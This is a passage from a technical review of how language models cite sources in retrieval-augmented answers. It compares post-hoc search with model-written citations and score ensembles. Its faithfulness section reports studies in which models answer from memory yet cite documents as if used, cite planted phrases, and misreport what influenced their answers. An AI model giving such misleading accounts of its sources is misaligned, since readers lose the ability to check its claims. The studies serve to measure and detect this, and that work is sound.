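The search found the right documents more often on every dataset, and the right passage more often on all but BioASQ. The gap depends on the model, though. Qwen3-8B with repair scored 81.0 for documents on ASQA, and with plain prompting it scored 58.1 on BioASQ, above the search. Yeginbergen and colleagues also tested ReClaim, an earlier constrained method that uses separately trained models for claims and evidence. With Qwen, ReClaim scored far higher than the search for passages on BioASQ (44.0 against 16.8), matched it on ExpertQA and scored lower on ASQA.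 With Gemma, ReClaim scored lower than the search on all three.

Two choices made the task easy for a search. First, each question had few documents to choose from, on average 1.6 for ASQA, 3.3 for ExpertQA and 5 for BioASQ. With one or two documents, it is hard to cite the wrong one. Second, Yeginbergen and colleagues removed about 350 ASQA and 500 ExpertQA examples whose documents gave background without stating the evidence directly. This is sensible for testing exact quotation, but it removes many cases of implicit evidence, where word matching should do worst.

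FullCite's strict format is also a disadvantage compared with search, which always returns a source. If the model failed to produce a valid citation after repeated attempts, the system declined to answer. With repair, this happened on about 40% of ASQA questions.

### Splitting the answer before searching

A search can miss evidence when a sentence makes several claims, so two teams in 2024 tried splitting answers into smaller parts before searching. Both studied only post-hoc methods, using commercial AI search engines' answers for which people had marked the supporting sentences.

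In *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension*, Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan (2024) had ChatGPT split each answer sentence into separate facts. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, then picked the document sentence that best supported each fact. It kept adding sentences as long as each one raised the estimated probability of support by more than 0.3. The table compares this system with BM25 and MonoT5, a model trained to score how well a text matches a query. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

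| Method | First citation only | First two | First four |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.67, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.65 | 0.27, 0.72 |
| MonoT5 | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.47, 0.68 | 0.28, 0.76 |
| Splitting and entailment | 0.55, 0.43 | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.48, 0.60 |

MonoT5 is best for a single citation, and BM25 is close behind. Splitting has much higher precision at four citations, mostly because it can stop before returning four. An answer sentence had only 1.6 supporting sentences on average, so a method that always returns four can't have an average precision above 0.40. Precision at four fell to 0.26 when Sancheti and colleagues removed the step-by-step selection and its stopping rule but kept the splitting, and only to 0.44 when they removed the splitting but kept the selection. BM25 with a good stopping rule might close much of the gap, but they didn't test that.

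*Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition* (Ramu, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) compared retrievers with language models that chose the evidence for a finished answer. MonoT5's first citation had an F1 of 0.61, while GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.39 when everything it returned was scored. GPT-4's precision of 0.26 and recall of 0.76 are almost the same as MonoT5's with four citations, 0.28 and 0.76. GPT-4's F1 was low because it cited too much, so the score doesn't show that GPT-4 ranked the evidence badly. The prompt told GPT-4 to list the most relevant evidence first, so Ramu and colleagues could have scored its first choice separately.

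They also tested how finely to split an answer. In one example, a sentence from an answer about painting cast iron recommends cleaning the iron and removing rust or old paint. Their coarse method splits the sentence into two pieces, one about cleaning and one about removing rust or paint. FActScore, an older method that aims for one fact per piece, splits it into four. FActScore also turns the answer's closing offer of more information into "This is a question", which no source could usefully support.

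Fine splitting lowered F1 for the first citation, especially for BM25, where it fell from 0.59 to 0.27. A short fragment contains few distinctive words, so many sentences match it about equally well. MonoT5's F1 fell only from 0.61 to 0.55. Coarse splitting raised both methods' scores by only 0.01 over whole sentences. It raised GPT-4's score more, from 0.39 to 0.42 on the search-engine answers and from 0.16 to 0.26 on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers.

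Coarse splitting is partly meant to skip sentences that need no source, but it still led to citations for 473 of 573 such sentences.

More recent work uses reasoning to link each part of the answer to its evidence. According to *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramanian, Basu and colleagues, 2026), existing post-hoc methods work well for answers copied from a source but struggle with reworded and multi-hop ones. Splitting the answer alone can't solve the multi-hop problem, because the answer "28 March 2004" in the coup example is a single fact that needs two documents.

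### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the number of sources a method can choose from. Sancheti and colleagues also used a dataset with fewer than three passages per question, where BM25's first citation was right 82% of the time, compared with 67% when it had to choose from about 130 sentences. ALCE's search chose from 100 passages and FullCite's from a handful of documents, so we can't tell from their scores whether search improved between 2023 and 2026.

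The model that writes the markers matters at least as much. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a citation F1 of 19.7 before the extra training, while GPT-4o had 65.6. Saxena and colleagues used that Llama model for nearly everything, so their preference for post-hoc citation may not hold for a model that cites well. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any in these comparisons, and I expect their markers have improved more than BM25 has.

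Answer length also affects which method scores higher. The next table shows Buchmann and colleagues' results by task for the three models that cited well. Each cell gives the score for the model's own markers, then the score for search after the answer.

| Task | Average answer | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (scientific articles) | 1 word | 64, 24 | 50, 22 | 59, 22 |
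| ContractNLI (contracts) | 1 word | 64, 50 | 53, 40 | 78, 57 |
| Wice (fact-checking) | 1 word | 47, 36 | 59, 48 | 70, 46 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 3 words | 49, 42 | 38, 44 | 75, 61 |
| QASPER (research papers) | 12 words | 76, 68 | 55, 62 | 57, 67 |
| GovReport (summaries) | 517 words | 62, 63 | 59, 74 | 71, 90 |

For one-word labels, the models' own citation markers always score higher than search, by 11 to 40 points. For summaries, search scores clearly higher with two models, and the two methods tie when the model is GPT-4. Buchmann and colleagues tested GPT-4 on at most 100 examples per task. They attribute the GovReport result to word overlap, because a summary repeats much of the document's wording. This fits CiteControl, where BM25 did far better on quoted answers than on yes/no questions.

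The grading in this table changes along with answer length. The first three tasks have labelled evidence, so a useless citation lowers the score. On the last three, a judge checks only whether the cited passages together support each statement. The search always returned two passages per statement, and on these tasks an unnecessary one didn't lower its score, so some of its success on long answers may come from the grading. GovReport, the summary task, has no human-labelled evidence, so the team used BM25's top matches instead. If Flan-T5-XL learned to cite from those matches, it was learning to imitate a search, so it is unsurprising that it did worse than one.

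The same model can score very differently depending on the measure. Zhang and colleagues report a citation F1 of 72.0 on LongBench-Cite for their trained 8-billion-parameter model, while Saxena and colleagues give it 13.4% on the same benchmark. Both measures are harmonic means of precision and recall, but Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the cited text supports the statement, and Saxena and colleagues counted matches with reference citations. Because the gap between papers can be this large, only scores within a single paper can be usefully compared.

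Other measures favour one method by design. FullCite's evaluation includes the similarity in meaning between a claim and its quotation. Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that a model which writes both together will tend to make them sound alike, whether or not the source supports the claim. On ASQA, the search scored 43 for similarity, while the other methods scored 52 to 74.

Citation counts can mislead too. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that checks the finished answer and removes retrieved documents that don't directly support it. This cut the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing answer quality. Readers have fewer documents to open, but they can't tell from the count alone whether the right ones remain.

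The choice of judge made a large difference in the repair tests, and it matters here too. Zhang and colleagues had people grade 150 responses from three models. The table shows citation F1 for those responses as judged by people, by GPT-4o and by TRUE, the judge that ALCE uses.

| Model | People | GPT-4o | TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 30.8 |
| Trained 8B model | 82.6 | 67.4 | 42.0 |
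| Trained 9B model | 75.8 | 63.6 | 47.1 |

People graded the most generously, partly because cited excerpts often contain references such as "he" or "our method" that GPT-4o couldn't resolve from the excerpt alone. GPT-4o still ranked the three models in the same order as people did, whereas TRUE ranked the 9B model first.

TRUE agreed better with people on ALCE's own shorter passages, where the recall of ChatGPT's citations on ASQA was 75.3 when graded by TRUE and 74.7 when graded by people. It was less reliable when it was also used to choose answers. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one that TRUE scored highest, recall rose by 8.6 points as graded by TRUE but only 4.6 as graded by people. As with VeriCite, using the same model to verify citations and to grade them could inflate the scores of post-hoc methods that verify their own citations. Human grading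 of both methods would avoid this, but among these comparisons only the one by Saxena and colleagues used it.

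## Experiments on whether a citation shows where the answer came from

The comparisons so far have measured whether the cited source supports the answer, rather than whether the model used it. A common argument for generation-based citation is that the model, unlike a search method, has access to what it used when it wrote the answer. Researchers have tested this by changing the documents or the model's internal state and checking whether the citations change. A model's citation markers carry some information about what it used, but too little for a reader to rely on.

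### The argument from access

When a model writes a citation marker in its answer to the coup question, the results of processing every document in the prompt are still available to it. If it took the date from document 4, some trace of that should remain. BM25 and dense retrievers use only the finished text. If one model took the date from document 4 and another from its training, but both wrote the same sentence, a search would return the same document for both. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) therefore call post-hoc citations unfaithful by design. They argue that citations written with the answer may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be.

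They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the claim and affected it. Their main concern is post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite by shallow means such as matching words. For example, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a document that agrees without using it to answer. This looks exactly like a faithful citation, so reading the document can't reveal the problem.

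The argument can fail in two ways. The model may write the citation marker without using the trace and pick a document that merely looks right. And even a perfect record of which documents the model used would help readers check the answer only if those documents also support it.

### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested one model, Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and was trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Then they took a phrase for which the model had cited a source, typically about four tokens long, added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. For example, the model answered "Carl Weathers" when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. After they added his name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address,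 the model cited that passage as well.

| Document that received the phrase | Attempts | New answers that repeated the phrase | Share of those that cited the document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues found that 57% of planted phrases attracted a citation, counting only answers that still contained the phrase. Counting all 702 attempts, the share is 39%. Their summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, is easy to misread as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

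The test shows that a few misplaced words in a document can lead the model to cite it, and BM25 can select a document for the same reason. It does not show that the original citations were wrong. The model kept citing the two documents it had cited for Carl Weathers, and it may well have used them.

The planted documents might have contained enough information to produce the answer, which would make citing them reasonable. To check, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the planted document, and it produced the phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases. When given the documents it had originally cited, it did so in 30% to 43%. Most of the planted documents were therefore probably not enough on their own. The low rate for the original documents is harder to explain. The model's wording may vary a lot with its context, or some of the original citations may also have been unfaithful.

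Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found lower rates. For each sentence of an answer, they inserted four of its words into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. The citation moved to that passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on a set of web passages. In one case, the model cited the article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker, but after they added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead.

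The difference from 57% may come largely from the citation format. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the planted one and keep the rest. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so their model could cite the planted document only by replacing the original citation.

Khan and Bhuyan also point out a more charitable reading. Their prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, and the planted passage contains the words of the answer, so the model may have cited it to follow the prompt. They have not checked by hand how often this reading fits.

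They ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web passages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points. However, the agents normally run their own searches, and in this test they had to use fixed passages.

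### Changing a fact in the sources

Planting words shows what attracts a citation marker, but not whether the answer came from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether answers came from memory. They found answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages, replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and that it had answered from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded most answers that gave both numbers or neither.

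Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages when it answered that the first iPhone was made on June 29, 1967. For a question about the Seljuk Empire, it answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave the date as 1866.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
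| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they cited claims from the passages. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation.

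Within the Qwen family, the rate of memory claims rose with model size, although only the gap between the smallest models and the largest is clear. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice as large, so size isn't the only factor. Abbas and colleagues couldn't test closed models, because their detection methods needed token probabilities with and without the documents.

The rate also depends heavily on how far they moved the date.

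| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used above) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model should reject a date that puts a film before the invention of cinema, but it has little reason to reject one that is three years off. The experiment therefore partly measures how absurd the edits were. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe the quantity as "resistance to contradicting evidence". They consider the smallest change the closest approximation to real reliance on memory.

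Even an experiment that makes the smallest change can't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The document and the model's memory usually agree in ordinary use, and the edited run can't show which one the model relied on in the original run. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value for 220 of the claims without any documents, yet it followed the false passages on 191 of those. It may have answered some of the 191 from memory when the passages were still correct, which would make the measured rate of unfaithful citations too low. A model could also have used the correct passage but rejected the false version, which would make the rate too high.

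Small details of the procedure also affect the rate. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the true year. Correcting this, and dropping cases where the question itself contained the value, lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four.

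In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the false value from the passages, the value from its memory, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The experiment wasn't designed for such answers, and Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. These answers are more useful to a reader than either value alone because they reveal the conflict.

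### Why a support judge missed the memory claims

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether a support judge could identify which claims came from the model's memory. They measured how often the judge gave a randomly chosen claim from memory a lower support score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. A judge based on DeBERTa scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other judges did little better.

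Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a document that agrees with its answer, so the judge finds real support. This is right for ordinary documents, and it sets a limit that no judge can overcome, because whether a document supports an answer doesn't depend on what the model read.

But this can't explain the result of their own experiment, where the edited passages contradicted the memory claims. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory claims cited a passage containing the claimed value, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Yet the judge scored the memory claims as better supported on average, 0.33 against 0.21. Its scores apparently reflected the shared topic and not the changed number, much as AttrScore-3B accepted many contradicted claims in the repair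 tests. A better judge would catch the wrong date, but it still couldn't detect a memory claim whose source happens to agree with it.

ContextCite, which works by deleting documents, also scored no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B (0.507). The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79 across the six models. But these signals mostly reflect what the model learned in training, and a model can still take a date from the passage when it has already learned that date. When Abbas and colleagues used such a signal to flag suspicious citations, at every setting fewer than half of the flags were correct.

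### Inside one model's citation decisions

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B to find out what makes it write a citation marker. They gave it short factual questions with one document each. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the document might read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or give the same kind of fact about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. At the end of the answer, they measured how much more likely the model was to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, than a full stop.

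Their method is called activation patching. As a model reads, each of its components produces numbers, called activations, that later components use. The researchers run the model once with the relevant document and once with the irrelevant one. They then copy a single component's activations from one run into the other and check whether the preference for a citation changes. Suppose the preference is +4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and copying one component's activations raises the −2 to +1. That component has restored 3 of the 6 points that separate the two runs, so its score is 0.5.

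No single component determines whether the model cites. Disrupting one attention head in the middle of the network removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but transplants that helped typically restored only 10% to 30%. Citing seems to require several conditions at once, which would explain why disrupting one component had a larger effect than transplanting one.

An important early condition for a citation is that a name in the document matches a name in the question. The network enriches its representation of "Uganda" in the document and passes information to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activations at that word in the question could restore or break the citation, although the question's text was the same in both runs. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those with the largest effect. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites may depend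 on a heuristic that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

The evidence for the matching is stronger than the evidence that it is shallow. The irrelevant documents stated the same kind of fact about other things, so the model could solve the task just by comparing names. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't name the capital. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far answering and citing overlap. They studied one model, analysed only examples with a clear preference, and supplied one document at a time, so the model had to decide whether to cite but not which document to cite.

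CiteControl suggests that when there are many documents, models don't choose citations only by matching names in the question. On MuSiQue, models cited the document at hop 0 most reliably, even though it shares hardly more words with the question than the distractors do. The models must have used something else to find it, perhaps the words of the answer.

Van Dort and Heuss then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Weakening the necessary ones removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On HotpotQA, which requires choosing among several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. The components seem to have more control over how readily the model cites than over which source it picks.

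### Direct comparisons and training

Unlike these experiments, *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran a search method on the same test as the other methods, and its results partly favour the argument from access. The researchers gave models 15 passages and images from a long document, kept the model's response fixed, and hid the sources that each method had chosen. The table shows how much more the response's log-probability per token fell than when they hid the same number of random sources. Higher numbers mean that the response relied more on the chosen sources. The search method is a dense retriever that uses the response's sentences as queries.

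| Model | What they tested | Model's own citations | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Single sentences | 0.349 | 0.216 |
| | Whole responses | 0.184 | 0.216 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Single sentences | 0.907 | 0.365 |
| | Whole responses | 0.267 | 0.248 |

For single sentences, the models' own citations pointed to sources that mattered more, by a wide margin for MiniCPM-o, but neither method was consistently ahead for whole responses. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because their citations came from a separate run and only responses with a valid citation counted. The single-sentence result is still a reason not to dismiss self-citation as mere word matching.

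Frontier models do poorly when asked what they relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questions that each came with an answer suggested by the user. They asked the models to end with a line naming any information their answer depended on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in four tries without it. The score averages how often a model credited influential suggestions and how often it correctly left out the others, so guessing gives 0.50. The models scored 0.50 to 0.66. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions but also 23% of those that had made no difference.

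Models may be less likely to report following a user's suggestion than following a document. When given passages that argued for a wrong answer, the open model Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake and credited passages that hadn't affected its answer. Zhou and colleagues then trained it on statements corrected to match how it behaved with and without the information. This raised its score on such passages from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, although the training didn't include that dataset. A model can therefore learn to report its dependence on a source much more accurately than it does by default. It may not be observing its own reasoning, however, since it could be estimating which answers it would have known without the source.

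### Use and support

A more accurate record of which sources a model used would lead to citations that better support its answers only if models mostly use the sources that support their answers. The evidence on that is mixed. Yan and colleagues ranked sources by how much hiding each one changed Qwen2.5-Omni's response, then compared the ranking with evidence that people had marked. This method ranked a marked source above an unmarked one 72% of the time, compared with 76% for vector search. But its top source was a marked one 66% of the time, compared with 53% for vector search.

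In a study of European human rights law, a passage's influence on the answer was a much better guide to what experts cited than its similarity to the question. Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, found almost no correlation between the two measures. When they ranked 50 retrieved passages by similarity, the paragraphs that experts had cited had an average rank of 37, worse than random order. A small model trained to predict influence moved them up to 11 or 12. However, the similarity search used only the question, so its poor result may be weak evidence about retrieval-based citation, which also uses the answer.

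One case in *ProvenAI* (2026) shows that even correct citations can omit documents that influenced a model's output. The model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and its citations matched the labelled evidence exactly. But removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations, while removing one of the cited documents had little effect.

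Reporting which sources a model used and showing which sources support its answer can require opposite citations. If a model answers from memory that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo, Wallat and colleagues would want it to leave out document 2 or name its memory as the source. Buchmann and Gurevych's rule still requires it to cite document 2. A model that reported perfectly what it used would therefore lose recall on their benchmark.

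The failures in this section don't make self-citation worse at finding sources that support an answer, and retrieval can find such sources without access to the model. For example, GPT-5.2's lead over Dragon on MuSiQue would stand even if GPT-5.2 had answered some of the questions from memory. But neither kind of citation reliably shows whether an answer depended on a particular source. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the model again without the source to see whether the answer changes.

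## Why averaging citation scores could help

A language model's citation markers and a search on its answer tend to miss different documents. A score ensemble, which adds up the scores that the methods give each document, might therefore find evidence that either method would miss alone. It can also make the citations worse, because a wrong document that one method scores highly can displace a correct one that the other found.

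### The weighted sum

For an answer r and a document s, Buchmann and Gurevych compute the combined score

M(r, s) = w₁ × M₁(r, s) + w₂ × M₂(r, s) + … + b

where M₁, M₂ and so on are the separate methods' scores, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. The system then cites the k documents with the highest totals. Every document gets the same b, so the constant can't change the ranking. Only the ratio of the weights matters, and weights of 5 and 5 rank documents exactly as 0.5 and 0.5 do.

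Buchmann and Gurevych set the weights by fitting a linear model to training examples, separately for each language model and dataset. In such a fit, each example is usually one document with its scores and a label, 1 if the answer needs the document and 0 if it doesn't. The weights and the constant are chosen to minimize the sum of (label − M)² over all examples. This isn't quite the right goal, because the sum includes errors on every document, even the many distractors that no method would cite, while recall at k depends only on which documents score highest.

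Fitting so few numbers takes little data. In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) combined BM25 with a dense retriever on nine search datasets, and the best weight settled after less than 5% of the training queries. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public research tool that adds vector similarity and BM25 scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, tuned on 500 synthetic queries. The tool uses this sum to find passages before the model writes, but the arithmetic is the same as for averaging citation scores.

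### Scores on different scales

A marker's score lies between 0 and 1, while BM25 has no upper limit. If "Congo" were as rare as "coup" in the earlier coup example, and so also weighed 2.64, the BM25 scores would be 5.31 for document 3 (the distractor), 5.28 for document 4 and 4.18 for document 2. If the model correctly cited documents 2 and 4 with a score of 0.95 each, adding the scores would give 6.23 for document 4, 5.31 for document 3 and 5.13 for document 2. The distractor would stay in the top two because its second "Congo" adds more to its score than a nearly certain marker adds to document 2's.

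The usual remedy is min-max normalisation, which replaces each score, question by question, with

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If at least one of the 20 documents shares no word with the query, the lowest score is 0, and the three BM25 scores become 1.00, 0.99 and 0.79. Adding the markers now gives 1.94 for document 4, 1.74 for document 2 and 1.00 for document 3, which is the right order.

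A weight could have the same effect on this question, since dividing BM25 by 5.31 equals weighting it by 0.19. But BM25 scores grow with the number of matching query words, so a question with twice as many matches would need about half that weight. Buchmann and Gurevych's formula has no separate normalising step, so their weights can correct for scale only on average across questions.

According to Bruch and colleagues, the choice of normalisation hardly matters. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order unchanged, and dividing every score by the same number only changes the effective weight, so for any one query a different weight can make up for a different normalisation. Skipping normalisation is riskier. On the three datasets used to train their dense retriever, adding raw BM25 scores made its rankings much worse. On the other datasets, raw scores often helped, apparently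 because BM25 generally did well there and its larger numbers dominated the sum.

Min-max normalising loses information about markers, though, because it gives the top document a 1 whatever its raw score. A lone marker with a score of 0.55 would count as much as one with 0.95.

Another option is to combine ranks instead of scores. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) introduced one way to do this, reciprocal rank fusion, in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. Each method gives a document 1 / (60 + rank), and the document's final score is the sum of these values. Reciprocal rank fusion needs no training examples, and in their tests it beat the best single search system by 4% to 5% on average.

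Applied to citation markers, this formula keeps all of the model's citations and fills the remaining places in the retriever's order, as long as the model cites no more than k documents. If a document that the model doesn't cite gets nothing from the model's list, then among 20 documents a cited one scores at least 1/80 + 1/80 = 0.025, and an uncited one at most 1/61 = 0.016. This method would suit closed models that don't return probabilities, but it can't correct a wrong marker. Bruch and colleagues also found that a weighted sum ranked documents better than reciprocal rank fusion on all nine datasets. They attribute this to ranks discarding how far apart the scores are.

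### A gain, a loss and a tie

The table shows three versions of the coup question, with invented scores that already lie between 0 and 1. The answer needs documents 2 and 4, the system cites two documents, and each method has a weight of 0.5.

| Situation | Method | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different gaps | Model's markers | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 4 |
| | Dense retriever | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2, 3 |
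| | Weighted sum | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.825 | **4, 2** |
| Confident mistake | Model's markers | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 3 |
| | Dense retriever | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2, 4 |
| | Weighted sum | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.40 | **3, 2** |
| Shared mistake | Model's markers | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4, 3 |
| | Dense retriever | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4, 3 |
| | Weighted sum | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.925 | **4, 3** |

When each method misses a different document, summing their scores finds both. The model's marker puts document 4 first, and the retriever's scores determine which uncited document comes second. We can hope for this on multi-hop questions, where models mostly stop citing too soon but the citations they do write are usually right. Part of the gain comes from citing two documents where the model cited one.

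Because of the model's confident mistake, averaging loses a document that the retriever had found. The model gives the distractor 0.95 and every other document 0, while the retriever's scores for documents 3 and 4 differ by only 0.40, so the model's scores determine their order in the average. When both methods score document 3 above document 2, no weighted average with positive weights can reverse that order.

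Equal weights are a poor choice here. Suppose the model's weight is w and the retriever's is 1 − w. In the example with different gaps, the weighted sum finds both documents at any w between about 0.10 and 1. In the example with the confident mistake, it finds both only if w is below about 0.30. Setting w to 0.2 therefore gets both questions right, and fitting w on labelled examples like these could produce that value.

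### When combining pays off

According to *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000), for an ensemble to beat its members, they must be accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning they make different errors. Suppose three classifiers each err 30% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens 21.6% of the time. If each errs 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 64.8%. If the three are identical, voting changes nothing because they all make the same mistakes.

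This only loosely supports an ensemble, because two methods can't form a majority. When a model and a retriever disagree, the outcome depends on their scores and weights.

In *Predicting the Performance of Linearly Combined IR Systems*, Vogt and Cottrell (1998) studied weighted sums of two methods' scores. They took 61 search systems from a public competition, formed all 1,830 pairs, and used the relevance labels to find the best weights for each pair on each of 20 queries. They concluded that combining helps most when at least one system is good, both return the same relevant documents, and they return different irrelevant ones. Relevant documents then receive scores from both systems, while irrelevant documents receive a score from only one.

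Citation meets these conditions only in part. A model and a retriever make different errors, but a model that stops early gives no score to much of the evidence, so the two often can't agree on it. Vogt and Cottrell also found that it helps if both systems distribute their scores similarly, but markers give nearly every document 0 and a few a score near 1, while a retriever spreads its scores out. The gain for citation therefore has to come mostly from the retriever scoring evidence that the model left unscored.

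In their study, averaging with the best possible weights improved on the better system for 88% of the pairs, but the median gain was only 5%.

Combining two methods can give worse results than using the better one alone if the other is weak. Bruch and colleagues' weighted sum ranked documents better than either of its component methods on all nine datasets. But in *Parameterized Dense-Sparse Fusion for Hybrid Retrieval* (2026), adding ranks with equal weight to both methods scored 0.479 on average across several datasets, while the dense retriever alone scored 0.519. The keyword method did badly on some of the datasets, which lowered the combined score. On one dataset, SciFact, the best weight for the dense retriever was 0.7 to 0.8, but the paper warns against copying that weight to other data.

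### The oracle improvement bound

Before fitting any weights, a developer can check whether two methods have anything to offer each other. Buchmann and Gurevych propose the oracle improvement bound for this. It assumes an oracle, an imaginary editor who knows the needed documents and replaces method a's wrong citations with correct ones from method b, without exceeding the allowed number. The possible improvement of a is

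I(b→a) = correct citations that a could gain from b / all needed documents

with both counts summed over all questions. The bound is the smaller of I(b→a) and I(a→b).

The three versions of the coup question need six documents in total. The model could gain 3/6 from the retriever, with document 2 in the version where the gaps differ and both documents in the version where the model made its confident mistake. The retriever could gain only 1/6 from the model, with document 4 in the version where the gaps differ. The bound is the smaller of these two gains, 1/6.

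The model alone finds two of the six documents and the retriever finds four. The oracle's edits bring either one to five, a gain of three for the model and one for the retriever. The smaller gain is the one that matters because it measures the improvement over the better method. The sum with equal weights still finds only four documents, because it gains one on one question and loses one on another relative to the retriever. With a weight of 0.2 on the model, the sum finds all five.

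A positively weighted sum of the markers' scores and one retriever's scores can't exceed this bound if the model cites at most k documents. A document that neither method cites has a marker score of 0, and at least k documents rank above it in the search. Adding the markers' scores can't move it above them. Combining the markers with two retrievers can exceed the bound, because a document that just misses the cut-off in both searches may have the highest sum. Buchmann and Gurevych's ensembles include both BM25 and Dragon, so the bound for any one pair doesn't limit them.

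Where no labels exist, Buchmann and Gurevych use a support judge. They count a possible gain when the judge accepts one method's citations for a statement and rejects the other's. As in the repair tests, a strict judge would reject documents 2 and 4 when it reads them separately, so this count misses the possible gain when one method finds only document 2 and the other finds only document 4.

### Why one set of weights is not enough

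The weight of 0.2 worked on all the questions where any weight could, but it fails if the question is instead about the capital of an invented country. The model reads in document 2 which town is the capital, and correctly cites documents 2 and 4 with scores of 0.90 each. The retriever can't have learned in training that this town is the capital, so it gives the distractor 0.90, document 4 0.50 and document 2 only 0.20. The weighted sum finds both needed documents only if the model's weight is above about 0.44, but the question where the model was confidently wrong required a weight below 0.30. No single weight gets both questions right, and fitting the weight will favour whichever kind of question is more common in the training data.

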